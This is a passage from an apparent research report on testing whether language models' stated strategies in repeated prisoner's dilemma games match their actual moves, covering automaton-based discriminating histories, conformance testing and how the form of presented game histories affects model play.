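Researchers can run code on histories its author may never have considered. In the study of hundreds of agents, they ran each program on all 5,461 histories of the other players' cooperation that can arise before a move in a seven-round, four-player game, repeating each one 30 times to allow for chance. A questionnaire covering that many histories would be far too long to give a model. The earlier study shows why such testing is useful, because two sets of cooperative strategies looked almost identical until accidental defections interrupted their cooperation. Under the plainest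 prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned an average of 2.99 points a round against one another, almost the full reward for mutual cooperation, and GPT-4o's earned 3.00. When every move had a 10% chance of being reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell to 2.07 and GPT-4o's to 2.62.

### What a test of the code tests

Comparing the program's moves with the declaration shows whether the translation is accurate. Testing whether the model follows its declaration requires the model's own moves, which may well differ from the program's. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* argues for using code partly because, in earlier research, models that chose one move at a time failed to notice even that an opponent was copying them. Current models may do much better, but a program can count betrayals without error over a thousand rounds, while the model that wrote it may lose track.

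Asking the model whether the finished program matches what it meant works only if the model can tell what the program will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* measured something close to that ability with a benchmark called SPARC, built from 239 prisoner's dilemma strategies in a public Python library. The model reads a program and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. To keep models from relying on names and comments, the researchers also tested versions with the comments and class names removed, and others with every name scrambled.

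OpenAI's o4-mini had the best result, scoring 88% on the code without comments or class names. It scored 84% when every name was scrambled. Programs that involve chance were harder to predict than deterministic ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Even a perfect score on SPARC would not show that a model can tell the four readings of "betrayed twice" apart, because SPARC covers only the cooperative path. All four readings prescribe cooperation for ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates, so the correct answer is the same for each.

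Running the translated program is more reliable than asking a model to predict its behaviour, and the SPARC researchers obtained their correct answers this way. An experimenter can run the program on a few short histories that contain defections, list the resulting moves and compare them with the declaration by hand. If the declaration does not determine one of those moves, the translator has supplied that part of the rule, and the other readings should remain candidates.

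## Choosing partner moves that separate the declared rule from its rivals

Once the declared rule and its rivals are written as automata, a computer can find partner moves that separate any two of them. It gives both automata the same partner moves and looks for the first point where one prescribes C and the other D.

### Running two rules side by side

The search works with pairs of states, one from each automaton. It begins with the two starting states in a queue and then repeats these steps:

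1. Take the first pair in the queue. If its two states have different moves, stop, because the partner moves that led there are a shortest discriminating history.
2. Otherwise, find the pair that follows if the partner cooperates and the pair that follows if the partner defects.
3. Add each of these to the end of the queue, along with the partner moves that led to it, unless the same pair has come up before.
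4. If the queue is empty, stop. The two rules prescribe the same move after every sequence of partner moves, so no choice of partner moves can separate them.

This is a breadth-first search, which checks shorter sequences of partner moves before longer ones. It always ends, because two automata with m and n states have only mn pairs of states.

Two readings of "cooperate unless betrayed twice", TF2T and "in total, once", share the states Clear, Warned and Punishing. The table lists the pairs in the order the search reaches them.

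| Partner's moves so far | TF2T | In total, once | Prescribed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clear | Clear | C and C |
| D | Warned | Warned | C and C |
| DC | Clear | Warned | C and C |
| DD | Punishing | Punishing | D and D |
| DCD | Warned | Punishing | C and D |

After DC the two rules are in different states, but both states prescribe C, so an observer can't tell the rules apart until one more defection makes their moves differ.

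The search assumes that each player follows its rule without error, so that the partner's moves alone determine the state.

The idea goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper on thought experiments with machines whose inner states an observer cannot see. *Conformance Testing*, by Lee and Yannakakis, credits that paper with the basic framework for testing such machines. It defines a separating sequence as a series of inputs that makes two states produce different outputs. Here the partner's moves are the inputs and the player's moves are the outputs. Engineers developed the theory to test circuits and, from the late 1980s, communication protocols. Lee and Yannakakis's 1996 survey of the subject, *Principles and Methods of Testing Finite-State Machines*, cites 153 works.

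### How long a discriminating history can be

If two rules with m and n states can ever play differently, some sequence of at most m + n − 1 partner moves will make them do so. This follows from a standard result in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Automata, experiments with*. In a single machine with r distinct states, an experiment of length r − 1 can tell any two states apart, and some machines need one that long. Two rules can be treated as one machine with m + n states.

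The proof starts by sorting all the states into two groups, those that prescribe C and those that prescribe D. Each pass then splits any group whose members would move to different groups after the same partner move, so each pass looks one partner move further ahead. Once a pass splits nothing, later passes can't either, because they start from the same groups. Every pass before that adds at least one group, and there can be at most m + n groups, so at most m + n − 2 passes split anything. This is one below the general bound because a player's opening move is visible before the partner has done anything.

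Some pairs need all m + n − 2 moves. A strategy that cooperates until its partner defects ten times in a row, and then defects, needs eleven states, while always cooperating needs one. Only ten consecutive defections can separate the two, which is the full 1 + 11 − 2 moves.

Most machines are much easier to separate. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, for almost all machines with r states, two inputs and two outputs, an experiment of length log₂ log₂ r + 4 can show which of two states the machine started in. For 65,536 states, that is only eight inputs. But "almost all" here refers to machines wired at random, and people don't choose strategies at random. A rule with a long count or a long wait is easy to state but can take many moves to expose.

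### Eight rules and four histories

Suppose a model has declared that it cooperates unless betrayed twice, and its partner has always cooperated so far. The candidates include five familiar rules that fit unbroken cooperation. One of these, TF2T, is also a reading of the declaration, and the declaration's three other readings are candidates too. The table gives each rule's next move after each of four sequences of partner moves, assuming the player has followed that rule throughout.

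| Rule | After D | After DD | After DCD | After DDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C | C | C | C |
| TFT | D | D | D | C |
| GRIM | D | D | D | D |
| WSLS | D | C | C | C |
| TF2T (in a row, once) | C | D | C | C |
| In a row, for ever | C | D | C | D |
| In total, once | C | D | D | C |
| In total, for ever | C | D | D | D |

In the WSLS row, each defection by the partner flips the rule's move and each cooperation leaves it unchanged, so WSLS cooperates whenever the partner has defected an even number of times. After the history D, WSLS switches to D. After DD, both players have just earned 1 point, so WSLS switches back to C. After DDC, it has just earned 3 and stays with C. In the DCD history, the partner cooperates in round 2 while WSLS defects, so WSLS earns 5 and stays with D. It then earns 1 when the partner defects in round 3, and returns to C.

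Under "in total, once", the partner's cooperation in round 2 of DCD does not clear the warning, so the defection in round 3 counts as the second and the player defects in round 4. In DDC, the player punishes in round 3, returns to Clear and cooperates in round 4.

"In a row, for ever" gives the opposite answers on those last two histories. In DCD, the partner's cooperation resets the count of betrayals, so the player is only in Warned when round 4 begins, and it cooperates. In DDC, the two defections in a row move the player into Punishing, which it never leaves, so it defects.

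All eight rows differ. The four readings of the declared sentence agree after D and after DD, so those histories test whether the model follows the sentence under any reading. DCD shows whether the betrayals have to be consecutive, and DDC shows whether the punishment ends.

The experimenter needs all four histories. Without D, three pairs have identical rows: ALLC and WSLS, TFT and "in total, once", and GRIM and "in total, for ever". Without DD, ALLC and TF2T have identical rows. Without DCD, the table doesn't show whether betrayals have to be consecutive. Without DDC, TFT has the same row as GRIM, and each reading that punishes once has the same row as the corresponding reading that punishes for ever.

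The same four histories can also identify rules that nobody considered when choosing the histories. Forgiver, for example, defects after a single defection, as TFT does, but cooperates after two in a row. Its row is D, C, D, C, which differs from the other eight.

### Finding a small set for many rules

Eight rules make 28 pairs. Running the search on each pair would give up to 28 histories, but many would be repeats, and one history usually separates many pairs. A simple way to choose a small set is to start with the candidate history that separates the most pairs, then keep adding the one that separates the most remaining pairs.

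We chose from histories of up to three partner moves, each time taking one that separates the most remaining pairs of rules. The first is DCD. Four rules play C after it and four play D, so it separates 4 × 4 = 16 of the 28 pairs. D separates 7 of the remaining 12 (DDC would separate as many), then DDC separates 4, and DD separates the last pair, ALLC and TF2T. This method does not always find the smallest possible set, but here it does.

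Three histories could not separate all eight rules, however long the histories were. Three answers of C or D can form only eight patterns, so the rules would have to use every pattern, and each history would have to divide them four against four. But GRIM and "in total, for ever" differ only when the partner has defected exactly once, so one of the histories would have to contain exactly one defection. After any such history, ALLC and all four readings of the declaration prescribe C, which puts at least five rules on the same side.

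Telling k different deterministic rules apart never takes more than k − 1 histories. All the rules start in one group, and each well-chosen history splits at least one group, so every rule is on its own after at most k − 1 histories. Lee and Yannakakis give a corresponding limit of n − 1 sequences, each of at most n − 1 inputs, for telling apart the n states of one machine.

### Covering the histories in live games

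A live game shows the model's reply at each stage of the partner's history. If a scripted partner plays D, D, C, the model's moves in rounds 2, 3 and 4 are its replies to D, DD and DDC. A second game scripted D, C, D gives its replies to D, DC and DCD. Two four-round games therefore cover all four histories. The partner's move in round 4 doesn't matter, because the model chooses before seeing it. Both games also include a reply to D, which gives a small check on whether the model's replies are stable.

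One longer game can also separate the eight rules, if the partner plays D, C, D, D, C. Only TFT, GRIM and WSLS retaliate against the first defection, and the partner's next two moves separate those three. After the defection in round 3, the two rules that count total betrayals punish, and their replies in round 5 show which one punishes forever. After the defection in round 4, the two rules that count consecutive betrayals also punish, while ALLC keeps cooperating. The partner's cooperation in round 5 shows whether that punishment ends.

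Lee and Yannakakis call such a script a distinguishing sequence. Whether a script separates the readings depends heavily on the order of its moves. If the partner opens with two defections, the two readings that punish for ever both reach Punishing in round 3 and stay there. Their moves are the same before and after that point, so no later move by the partner can separate them.

Some lists have no distinguishing sequence. This happens if the experimenter adds a ninth rule that always cooperates, except that it defects for ever if the partner opens with two defections. Only a game that opens that way can separate this rule from ALLC, but such a game cannot separate the two readings that punish for ever, so the experimenter has to start a second game.

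In automata testing, a reset is a return to the starting state. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* points out that resets can take a lot of effort when each one needs human intervention. Resetting a language model is easy, since the experimenter only has to open a new conversation. Several short games are usually safer than one long game, because an early slip by the model in a long game can alter everything that follows. If the experimenter instead supplies a finished record, the table can also change, since the record has to assign the model past moves that its rule might not have made.

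### Fixed and adaptive tests

The experimenter can fix all the histories in advance or choose each one based on the previous answers. This second, adaptive approach identifies any of the eight rules with three answers instead of four. It starts with DCD, which leaves four candidates however the model replies.

| Answer after DCD | Second history | Answer | Third history | If C | If D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
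| C | DD | C | D | ALLC | WSLS |
| C | DD | D | DDC | TF2T | In a row, for ever |
| D | D | C | DDC | In total, once | In total, for ever |
| D | D | D | DDC | TFT | GRIM |

Choosing histories adaptively saves only one answer in four here, but the advantage grows with the number of rules. If every question split the remaining candidates in half, as few as ten adaptive answers could separate a thousand deterministic rules, whereas a fixed set could need up to 999 histories in the worst case. Lee and Yannakakis describe a related advantage for single sequences. Deciding whether a machine has a fixed distinguishing sequence is computationally intractable, and the sequence may be exponentially long. An efficient method can decide whether an adaptive sequence exists and, if so, construct one of manageable length.

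One wrong answer sends the adaptive test down the wrong branch. Suppose a model follows TFT but mistakenly cooperates after DCD. The experimenter moves on to DD, where the model correctly defects, and then to DDC, where it correctly cooperates. Using the table, the experimenter now identifies the model as TF2T, with no sign of a mistake in the three answers.

With the fixed set, the same slip produces D, D, C, C, which matches none of the eight rows, so the experimenter at least learns that something is wrong. But this protection depends on which rules are on the list. A rule that punishes each defection for exactly two rounds, whatever the partner does meanwhile, also gives D, D, C, C. If that rule were among the candidates, the slip would again look like a clean match. Repeating each question reduces the risk in both kinds of test.

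A fixed set of histories is usually better than adaptive questions for testing a declared rule. There are few plausible rivals, querying a model costs little, and an experimenter who publishes the histories and predictions beforehand cannot steer the test towards a preferred result. Adaptive questions are more useful afterwards, if the answers fit no candidate rule and the experimenter needs to find out what the model is doing.

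### When a test move has a cost

In ordinary play, a player has to give up points to learn the other's rule. Suppose another round follows with probability 0.9 and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Steady mutual cooperation then has an expected total of 30 points. Against TFT, a player who defects once and then cooperates gets 5 points, then 0, then mutual cooperation again, for an expected total of 29.3, only 0.7 points less.

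Against GRIM, the same defection ends cooperation for good. The player's best response is then to defect as well, for an expected total of 14 points instead of 30. But a player who never defects against ALLC will never discover that defecting every round would have earned 50. Telling GRIM from ALLC requires a defection, so a player who can't restart the game can't do as well as possible against both.

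Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1990s with programs that learned about their opponents. The program in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) assumed that an opponent's strategy was a finite automaton, inferred the automaton from the moves it had seen, and worked out the best reply. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) found that such a learner did better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than players who never adapted and players trained by reinforcement learning. Deliberate exploration improved its results further.

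A learner that keeps a single model of its opponent can't easily tell when exploration is worth the risk. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) had the learner keep several possible models, assign each a probability, and judge every move by its expected long-run effect. With the figures above, if the opponent must be either ALLC or GRIM, defecting is worth more than cooperating once the probability of ALLC exceeds 4/9. Below that, a sensible player cooperates, even though it won't learn which opponent it faces.

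An experimenter who tests a declaration can script partner moves that lose points, because the scripted partner's score doesn't matter. An ordinary partner who plays to win has good reason to avoid the moves that would reveal the model's rule, so records of competent play may contain few useful histories.

### Testing against every rule of a given size

A list of eight rules leaves out many others. Conformance testing is a stronger approach. The tester compares a machine with its specification and tries to exclude every possible fault up to some limit. Here, the declared rule is the specification and the model is the machine.

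Lee and Yannakakis distinguish two kinds of fault. In an output fault, the machine produces the wrong output, as when a model cooperates although its rule requires it to punish. In a transfer fault, the machine enters the wrong state, as when a model keeps counting a betrayal that its rule requires it to forget. A transfer fault may not affect the next move, so the tester has to add inputs that reveal which state the machine has reached.

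The usual method is to visit every state of the specification, try every input there, and check which state the machine has reached. For TF2T, the tester does this check by noting the model's current move, having the partner defect, and noting the model's next move. The two moves are C and C in Clear, C and D in Warned, and D and D in Punishing.

The three states can be reached with no partner moves, with D and with DD. Trying C and D from each of them, and then adding the defection for the check, gives four scripted games once shorter scripts contained in longer ones drop out:

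- C, D
- D, C, D
- D, D, C, D
- D, D, D, D

In each game the experimenter also records the model's reply to the last partner move. If every reply in the four games, which use 13 scripted moves, agrees with TF2T, no other rule with three states or fewer fits, as long as the model's rule is deterministic and responds only to the partner's moves. This result covers all 3⁶ × 2³ = 5,832 ways to fill in the moves and transitions of a three-state automaton, some of which describe the same rule.

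This is a much stronger result than a match against a list of eight, and it takes only slightly more work. It also addresses the concern that the experimenter may have picked the table's rivals to suit the declaration.

### Rules that a finite test cannot exclude

The guarantee covers rules with at most three states, and the model's answers don't show that its rule is that simple. For example, the declaration could be read as a rule in which the player counts total betrayals and punishes for ever, but forgets an earlier betrayal after five cooperative rounds in a row. This rule gives the same answers as "in total, for ever" on the four histories in the eight-rule table. The two rules first differ after the partner defects, cooperates five times and defects again.

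The experimenter could add that history to the test, but a rule that forgets after six rounds would then pass. Moore proved that this problem always remains, because for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from the first. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that if the longest test has N inputs, a machine can behave exactly like the specification for N inputs and differently after that. *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem* (Fields, 2012) restates Moore's result as showing that observations can set a lower limit on the number of states a system has, but never an upper one.

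In a game with a known length of ten rounds, the partner can make its first nine moves in 512 ways, so 512 scripted games would show how a deterministic player responds to all of them. But knowing when the game will end may affect how the model plays, and the results would not establish how it plays longer games.

For games without a fixed end, a tester has to assume some limit on the number of states in the model's rule. Each extra state allowed adds one more arbitrary partner move before the final check, which doubles the number of games needed. For TF2T, four games are enough if the model's rule has at most three states, but the same method needs eight for at most four states and 4,096 for at most thirteen. Vaandrager and Melse write that, in general, the size of a complete set of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states allowed.

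The number of states is also a poor guide to which rules are plausible. "Play TF2T for ten rounds, then always defect" takes a few words to state, but its automaton needs 26 states because it must count the rounds. The general method would need about 34 million games to guarantee detecting every rule of that size, but a single game of eleven rounds detects this rule, even if the partner always cooperates.

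Vaandrager and Melse object to the usual limit for a similar reason, since adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states. They propose assuming instead that a few inputs can reach any hidden state from the states the tester already knows how to reach. Some standard sets of tests also cover the much larger class that meets this assumption. In the TF2T example, the eight games that exclude other four-state rules also exclude rules with up to seven states, provided that each state is at most one partner move away from the starting state or the states reached by D or DD.

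Short games still can't reveal behavior that appears only late in play. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* warns that breaking a long test into separate pieces can reduce the chance of finding faults that involve extra states. An experimenter whose main comparison uses four-round games should therefore add at least a few long ones that include a defection after a long stretch of cooperation and a return to cooperation after a long punishment. These games test for the counters and time limits that people readily put into words, and they require much less testing than raising the limit on states.

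The experimenter therefore has to state which rival rules the test covered. After the four games above, an experimenter can report that the model's answers matched TF2T and no other deterministic rule with up to three states. After the eight-rule test, the same answers would show only that TF2T fits and the other seven rules do not.

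## Presenting a constructed history to the model

An experimenter can present a sequence of partner moves, such as D, DD, DCD or DDC, by describing only the last round or two in the prompt, by showing the model a transcript of the whole game, or by having a scripted partner play the moves live. With the first two methods, the experimenter also chooses the model's own earlier moves, and these can affect which move a rule prescribes next.

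### Three forms

| Form | What the model sees | Who chose its past moves | Rules the form can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the last round or two | Both sides' moves in those rounds only | The experimenter | Rules that look back one or two rounds |
| Static transcript | Both sides' moves in every round | The experimenter | Any rule, even after moves it would never have made |
| Live play against a scripted partner | Both sides' moves in every round so far | The model | Any rule, but only after histories that the model's own moves reach |

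Summarizing the history requires the fewest prompts. Five prompts cover a memory-one rule, and Pal and colleagues obtained most of their strategies this way. A rule with two rounds of memory takes 21.

A one-round summary can't test a rule that counts two betrayals. Under any reading of "cooperate unless betrayed twice", the player still cooperates in round 2 after its partner defects in round 1. Whether the partner has played D or DD, the model therefore cooperated and its partner defected in the last round, so the two summaries are identical. The rule prescribes cooperation after the first history and defection after the second, so neither answer would confirm or contradict the declaration.

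A two-round summary solves the problem only if the betrayals have to be consecutive. The last two rounds of CCD and DCD again look identical, with mutual cooperation followed by a betrayal, but a player who counts total betrayals cooperates after CCD and defects after DCD.

A static transcript can include both counts. It also gives every repetition the same prompt, so fifty answers to one transcript estimate a single probability of cooperating. In live play, repetitions can produce different histories. Suppose a model cooperates half the time after one betrayal, and its partner opens with two defections. By round 3, the model will have played C, C in half the games and C, D in the other half, so the experimenter has to analyse the round 3 replies separately for each history.

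Live play has the advantage that nobody has to invent the model's moves. But it can't show how a model would continue after a defection it never makes, unless the experimenter reverses one of its moves, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues did at random. A transcript can include such a defection, so an experimenter can separate the two versions of grim trigger, which differ only in what they do after the player's own slip.

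Live play can differ little from a static transcript. If only the record of moves carries over from earlier rounds, the model in round 4 receives exactly the text that a static transcript of the same moves would contain, so it should give each answer with the same probability. The two forms differ more when the conversation keeps the model's earlier replies, especially any reasoning it wrote before choosing.

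### When the experimenter supplies the model's moves

In live play, the partner histories D, DD, DCD and DDC distinguish all eight rules considered earlier. They no longer distinguish WSLS from GRIM if the experimenter presents them as transcripts and fills in the model's moves from one reading of its declaration, "in total, for ever".

WSLS's response depends only on what the player earned in the last round. The table shows this response for each transcript and adds a fifth history, DDD.

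| Partner's moves | Moves supplied for the model | Last round (model, partner) | WSLS | GRIM | WSLS in live play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | C | C, D | D | D | D |
| DD | C, C | C, D | D | D | C |
| DCD | C, C, C | C, D | D | D | C |
| DDC | C, C, D | D, C | D | D | C |
| DDD | C, C, D | D, D | C | D | D |

In the first three transcripts, the model has just cooperated with a defector and earned nothing, so WSLS switches to D. In the fourth, DDC, the supplied rule prescribes punishment by round 3, so the model has just defected against a cooperator and earned 5 points, and WSLS stays with D. WSLS therefore gives DDDD. GRIM gives the same four answers because the partner has defected at least once in every transcript.

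In live play, WSLS would have retaliated in round 2, so a second D from the partner would have produced mutual defection. The memory-one forms of WSLS and GRIM differ only after mutual defection, and none of the original four transcripts ends with it.

When the opponent's moves are DDD, WSLS and GRIM again prescribe different next moves. The supplied rule has the model play C, C and then D, so both players defect in round 3. WSLS then switches to C because it earned only 1 point, while GRIM keeps defecting. In live play, the same opponent moves would not distinguish the two rules, because both would play D in round 4.

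Forgiver has a similar problem. Its live answers to the first four histories are D, C, D, C, but it answers the transcripts with D, D, D, C, the same as TFT. After DDD, Forgiver cooperates and TFT defects, so the fifth transcript separates this pair as well.

Experimenters can avoid such surprises by computing every prediction from both players' moves in the record the model will see. This may change the predictions for rules that depend on the player's own moves, but not for rules that depend only on the partner's moves, such as TFT and TF2T.

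The supplied moves in these five transcripts fit all four readings of "cooperate unless betrayed twice", so the experimenter can write them without choosing a reading. Longer histories don't always allow this. If the opponent plays DCDD, for example, the model's move in round 4 should be D under readings that count total betrayals and C under readings that count betrayals in a row. The experimenter then has to prepare two versions or let the model play the game live.

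A supplied move may also act as a precedent. A model that would normally play TFT may keep cooperating if the DD transcript shows it cooperating after the partner's first defection. To check for this, the experimenter can vary the model's supplied moves while keeping the partner's moves fixed. If the declared rule ignores the player's own moves, the model's answers should stay the same.

### How the record affects the answers

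The record should affect a player who responds to its partner. But parts of the record that the declared rule ignores, such as rounds from long ago or the page layout, can also affect the player's moves, which is a problem for the test.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds each player could see. Cooperation declined with longer visible histories in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one past round. But the cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with eighty.

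Longer histories contain more text as well as more defections. To separate their effects, the researchers kept the visible history at eighty rounds of a trust game in which each player gets 10 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. They left only the most recent rounds real and replaced the older ones with synthetic rounds in which both players cooperated. The table shows the cooperation rates, each averaged over three runs.

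| Model | All 80 rounds real | 40 real | 10 real | 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 32% | 66% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 12% | 71% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 11% | 46% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 13% | 26% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 29% | 33% | 45% |

Every prompt showed eighty rounds, so length alone can't explain these differences. The differences don't measure the effect of the synthetic rounds on a single decision, because the players kept responding to each other, and one cooperative move could lead to another and enlarge that effect.

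A second version put defections into the synthetic rounds. The game was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5 and the lower claimant gets a bonus. Liu and colleagues counted only a claim of 5 as cooperation. With two real rounds and 78 synthetic ones, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time when every synthetic round showed two claims of 5, but 3% of the time when some synthetic rounds instead showed two claims of 2. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 52% to 29%, while both Llama models stayed at about 100%.

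TF2T gives the same answer to DD whether those are the only two rounds or come after 78 rounds of cooperation, but a model that mostly follows TF2T may still react to the earlier 78. An experimenter who wants a long record should therefore test several kinds of padding before the same last two rounds. Liu and colleagues did not do this because the last two rounds in their design came from live play.

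The layout seems to matter less, though its effect varies between models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with four models and thirty games per condition. They showed the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. When copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 6.2 percentage points less with plain sentences than with a plain table. The largest difference between any two layouts was 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash (not statistically significant), 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.2.

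Ye and colleagues also had each model play live against TFT, ALLC, ALLD and a partner that moved at random. Adding statistics to the sentences changed Claude Haiku's cooperation rate by an average of 11.4 points against these partners, compared with 2.3 against a copy of itself. The 11.4 is an average of absolute differences, so chance variation inflates it somewhat. Still, a layout that hardly matters between two cooperative copies may matter more when the partner defects, as happens in most discriminating histories.

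The statistics raise a separate problem for rules that depend on a count, because they include the number of rounds in which the player cooperated and the partner defected. A model that claims to punish after two betrayals in total can read that number instead of counting the betrayals itself. The experimenter should leave the number out if the question is whether the model can keep count, and could add it in a second condition to see whether counting was the difficulty.

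### What to hold fixed

If the model described its rule for one game and then played another, a mismatch between declaration and play is little evidence against the declaration. The payoffs should therefore be the same on both occasions, including their scale, since Han and colleagues tested whether rescaling alone changes how models play.

The moves should also keep the names used in the declaration. Ye and colleagues compared the usual labels, "cooperate" and "defect", with wording in which players either cooperate fairly or exploit the other person. The second wording raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19.3 points. It had no significant effect on Claude Haiku or Gemini and a small effect on DeepSeek. A declaration about "defecting" may not carry over to a prompt about "exploiting", or to one that calls the moves L and R.

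The horizon needs particular care with static transcripts, because a prompt for a single decision can look like the end of the game. *CoopShift*, by Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), tested how much the wording matters. It asked seven families of open models, each at three stages of training, for single decisions in round 41 of seven games. The prompt showed either no history or the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of one of seven scripted patterns, making 22 history conditions. In one pattern everyone cooperated, in another only the model did, and in a third only its partners did.

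The model saw each history under two sets of instructions. The first described the current round as the last. The second gave a 99% chance of another round, explained that later rounds would reveal the current move, and set the goal of maximising long-run points. Averaged over all histories, the second set raised restraint in a game about a shared resource from 44% to 59%. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose only from 61% to 64%, and the effect varied widely between model families. In the traveler's dilemma, average claims fell by 12.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

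These averages don't reveal the models' rules, because they combine histories after which a reciprocal player should cooperate with histories after which it should defect. Analysing each pattern of history separately could be more informative. For example, the partners make the same moves when everyone cooperates as when only the partners do, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of the moves supplied as the model's own.

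*CoopShift* also compared prompts that showed records of earlier games with prompts that hid them, using a game about contributing to a shared pool. In a declared final round, withholding always pays more, regardless of what happened before. Showing the record still reduced contributions by an average of 16 points in models trained on demonstrations and 12 in models with further training on preferences or rewards, with large differences between model families. Declaring a final round therefore doesn't reliably stop the record from affecting a model's choices.

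The experimenter should also allow the same amount of reasoning before the declaration and before each move. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama 3.3 70B played the trust game with eighty visible rounds and cooperated in every round when it had to answer at once, but in only 7% of rounds when it reasoned first, the largest such gap in the study. Reasoning can also have the opposite effect. In the traveler's dilemma with forty visible rounds, Llama 4 Scout claimed 5 in 96% of its decisions with reasoning and almost never without it. Its average earnings of 4 points without reasoning suggest that it settled on claims of 4 instead. If a model reasons at length before declaring a rule but then has to choose its moves at once, that difference alone may explain a mismatch between the rule and the moves.

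### Keeping or removing the declaration

The test measures different things depending on whether the model's declared strategy stays in the prompt. If the model can read its declaration while it plays, moves that match the declaration show that the model keeps to a stated plan. If the experimenter removes the declaration and starts a new conversation, matching moves show that the model described its own behaviour correctly.

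Researchers can present the same histories with or without a reminder of the model's declared strategy. The version with the reminder suits a user who lets a model negotiate based on its announced policy and mainly wants to know whether it will stick to that policy. Someone who wants to rely on models' accounts of themselves needs the version without the reminder.

When the model can still see its declaration, the test needs a comparison. The experimenter can ask the model to play by a different rule, chosen at random and written in the same style. If the model follows the assigned rule as closely as its own, the match on its own rule reflects a general ability to carry out instructions. The model's own moves in the constructed history also have to agree with the declaration. Otherwise the model sees evidence that it has already broken its declared plan, and may reasonably conclude that the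 plan no longer applies.

Even the layout of the statement can matter. Ye and colleagues gave models a short description of a strategic player who looks for patterns to exploit. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of their decisions when the description was in prose, but in only 23% when much the same content was in a bulleted list. The rate was 97% with a table worded almost like the list, so the small changes of wording are unlikely to explain the drop. The average difference between prose and list was smaller against the four fixed partners, at 27 points. An experimenter who keeps a declaration in the prompt should therefore copy it exactly as the model wrote it, including its layout.

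### A past the model did not choose

A model may give less weight to past moves if it doesn't treat them as its own. The nearest evidence comes from conversations about harmless preferences. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,527 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted a false earlier reply in which the model took the opposite side, and asked it for one final answer.

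Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference. In 28% of these conversations, it did so but still identified the false reply as its own when asked. In another 4%, it recognised the insertion but followed it anyway. Across three ways of inserting text, it recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, and it never disowned text it had written. A model can therefore depart from a constructed history without recognising it as false, so asking "did you make these moves?" would not be an adequate check.

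This suggests that, in a game, a model might ignore a record of unusually patient play and return to its normal way of playing. But the comparison is loose, because Wang and colleagues placed a full paragraph in the model's own turn, while most game prompts list the model's moves in text that the user supplies. They also found that a mismatch of style mainly affects whether models recognise an insertion, while a mismatch of preference mainly affects whether they return to their usual answer. A bare C or D has almost no style, but it can conflict with what the model would have chosen.

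Style matters more when the supplied history includes reasoning. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared how five chat models processed their own answers and the other models' answers to the same questions. Every model was more certain about each next token when the answer was its own. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. This difference can disturb a test even if the model doesn't consciously notice it, so an experimenter who needs earlier reasoning in the transcript should take it from the model's own games.

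The experimenter can play a scripted game live with the whole conversation retained, then show the same moves as a transcript in a new conversation. If the model's answers differ, the form of presentation matters for that model. A third version can tell the model that it is taking over from another player, which removes any pretence about who made the moves.

### Conditional and live choices in people

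Experimental economists have long asked a similar question about people. In the strategy method, participants say in advance what they would do in each situation, and researchers compare these choices with decisions in live play. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier survey of 29 such comparisons. Sixteen found no difference, four found one and nine gave mixed results.

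*Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025) compared the two methods in groups of five who moved one after another and could see how many of the previous two players had cooperated. Cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the methods. Each person moved only once in a sequence, so the result doesn't cover a long history of a player's own decisions.

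Hu and colleagues found that the way people are asked for a strategy affects how closely it matches live play. In their games, two players take turns either to end the game by taking the larger share of a sum of money or to pass. When people stated only the point at which they would stop, they tended to stop later than in live play. When they chose a move for every possible turn, including turns that their own earlier choices ruled out, the results differed significantly from live play in only one of six games. The fuller plan was therefore the better guide to live play, which gives some support for asking a model what it would do after each history, in addition to asking it to state its rule in a sentence.

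People can also practise before they commit to a strategy. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, participants first played live practice games against themselves, and later watched their chosen strategies play out round by round. The researchers still list a possible difference from live behaviour as the method's main drawback. Models may differ from people here, because a person answering a conditional question knows that the situation is hypothetical, while a model reading a transcript may be unable to tell.

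## Scoring the answers and explaining a mismatch

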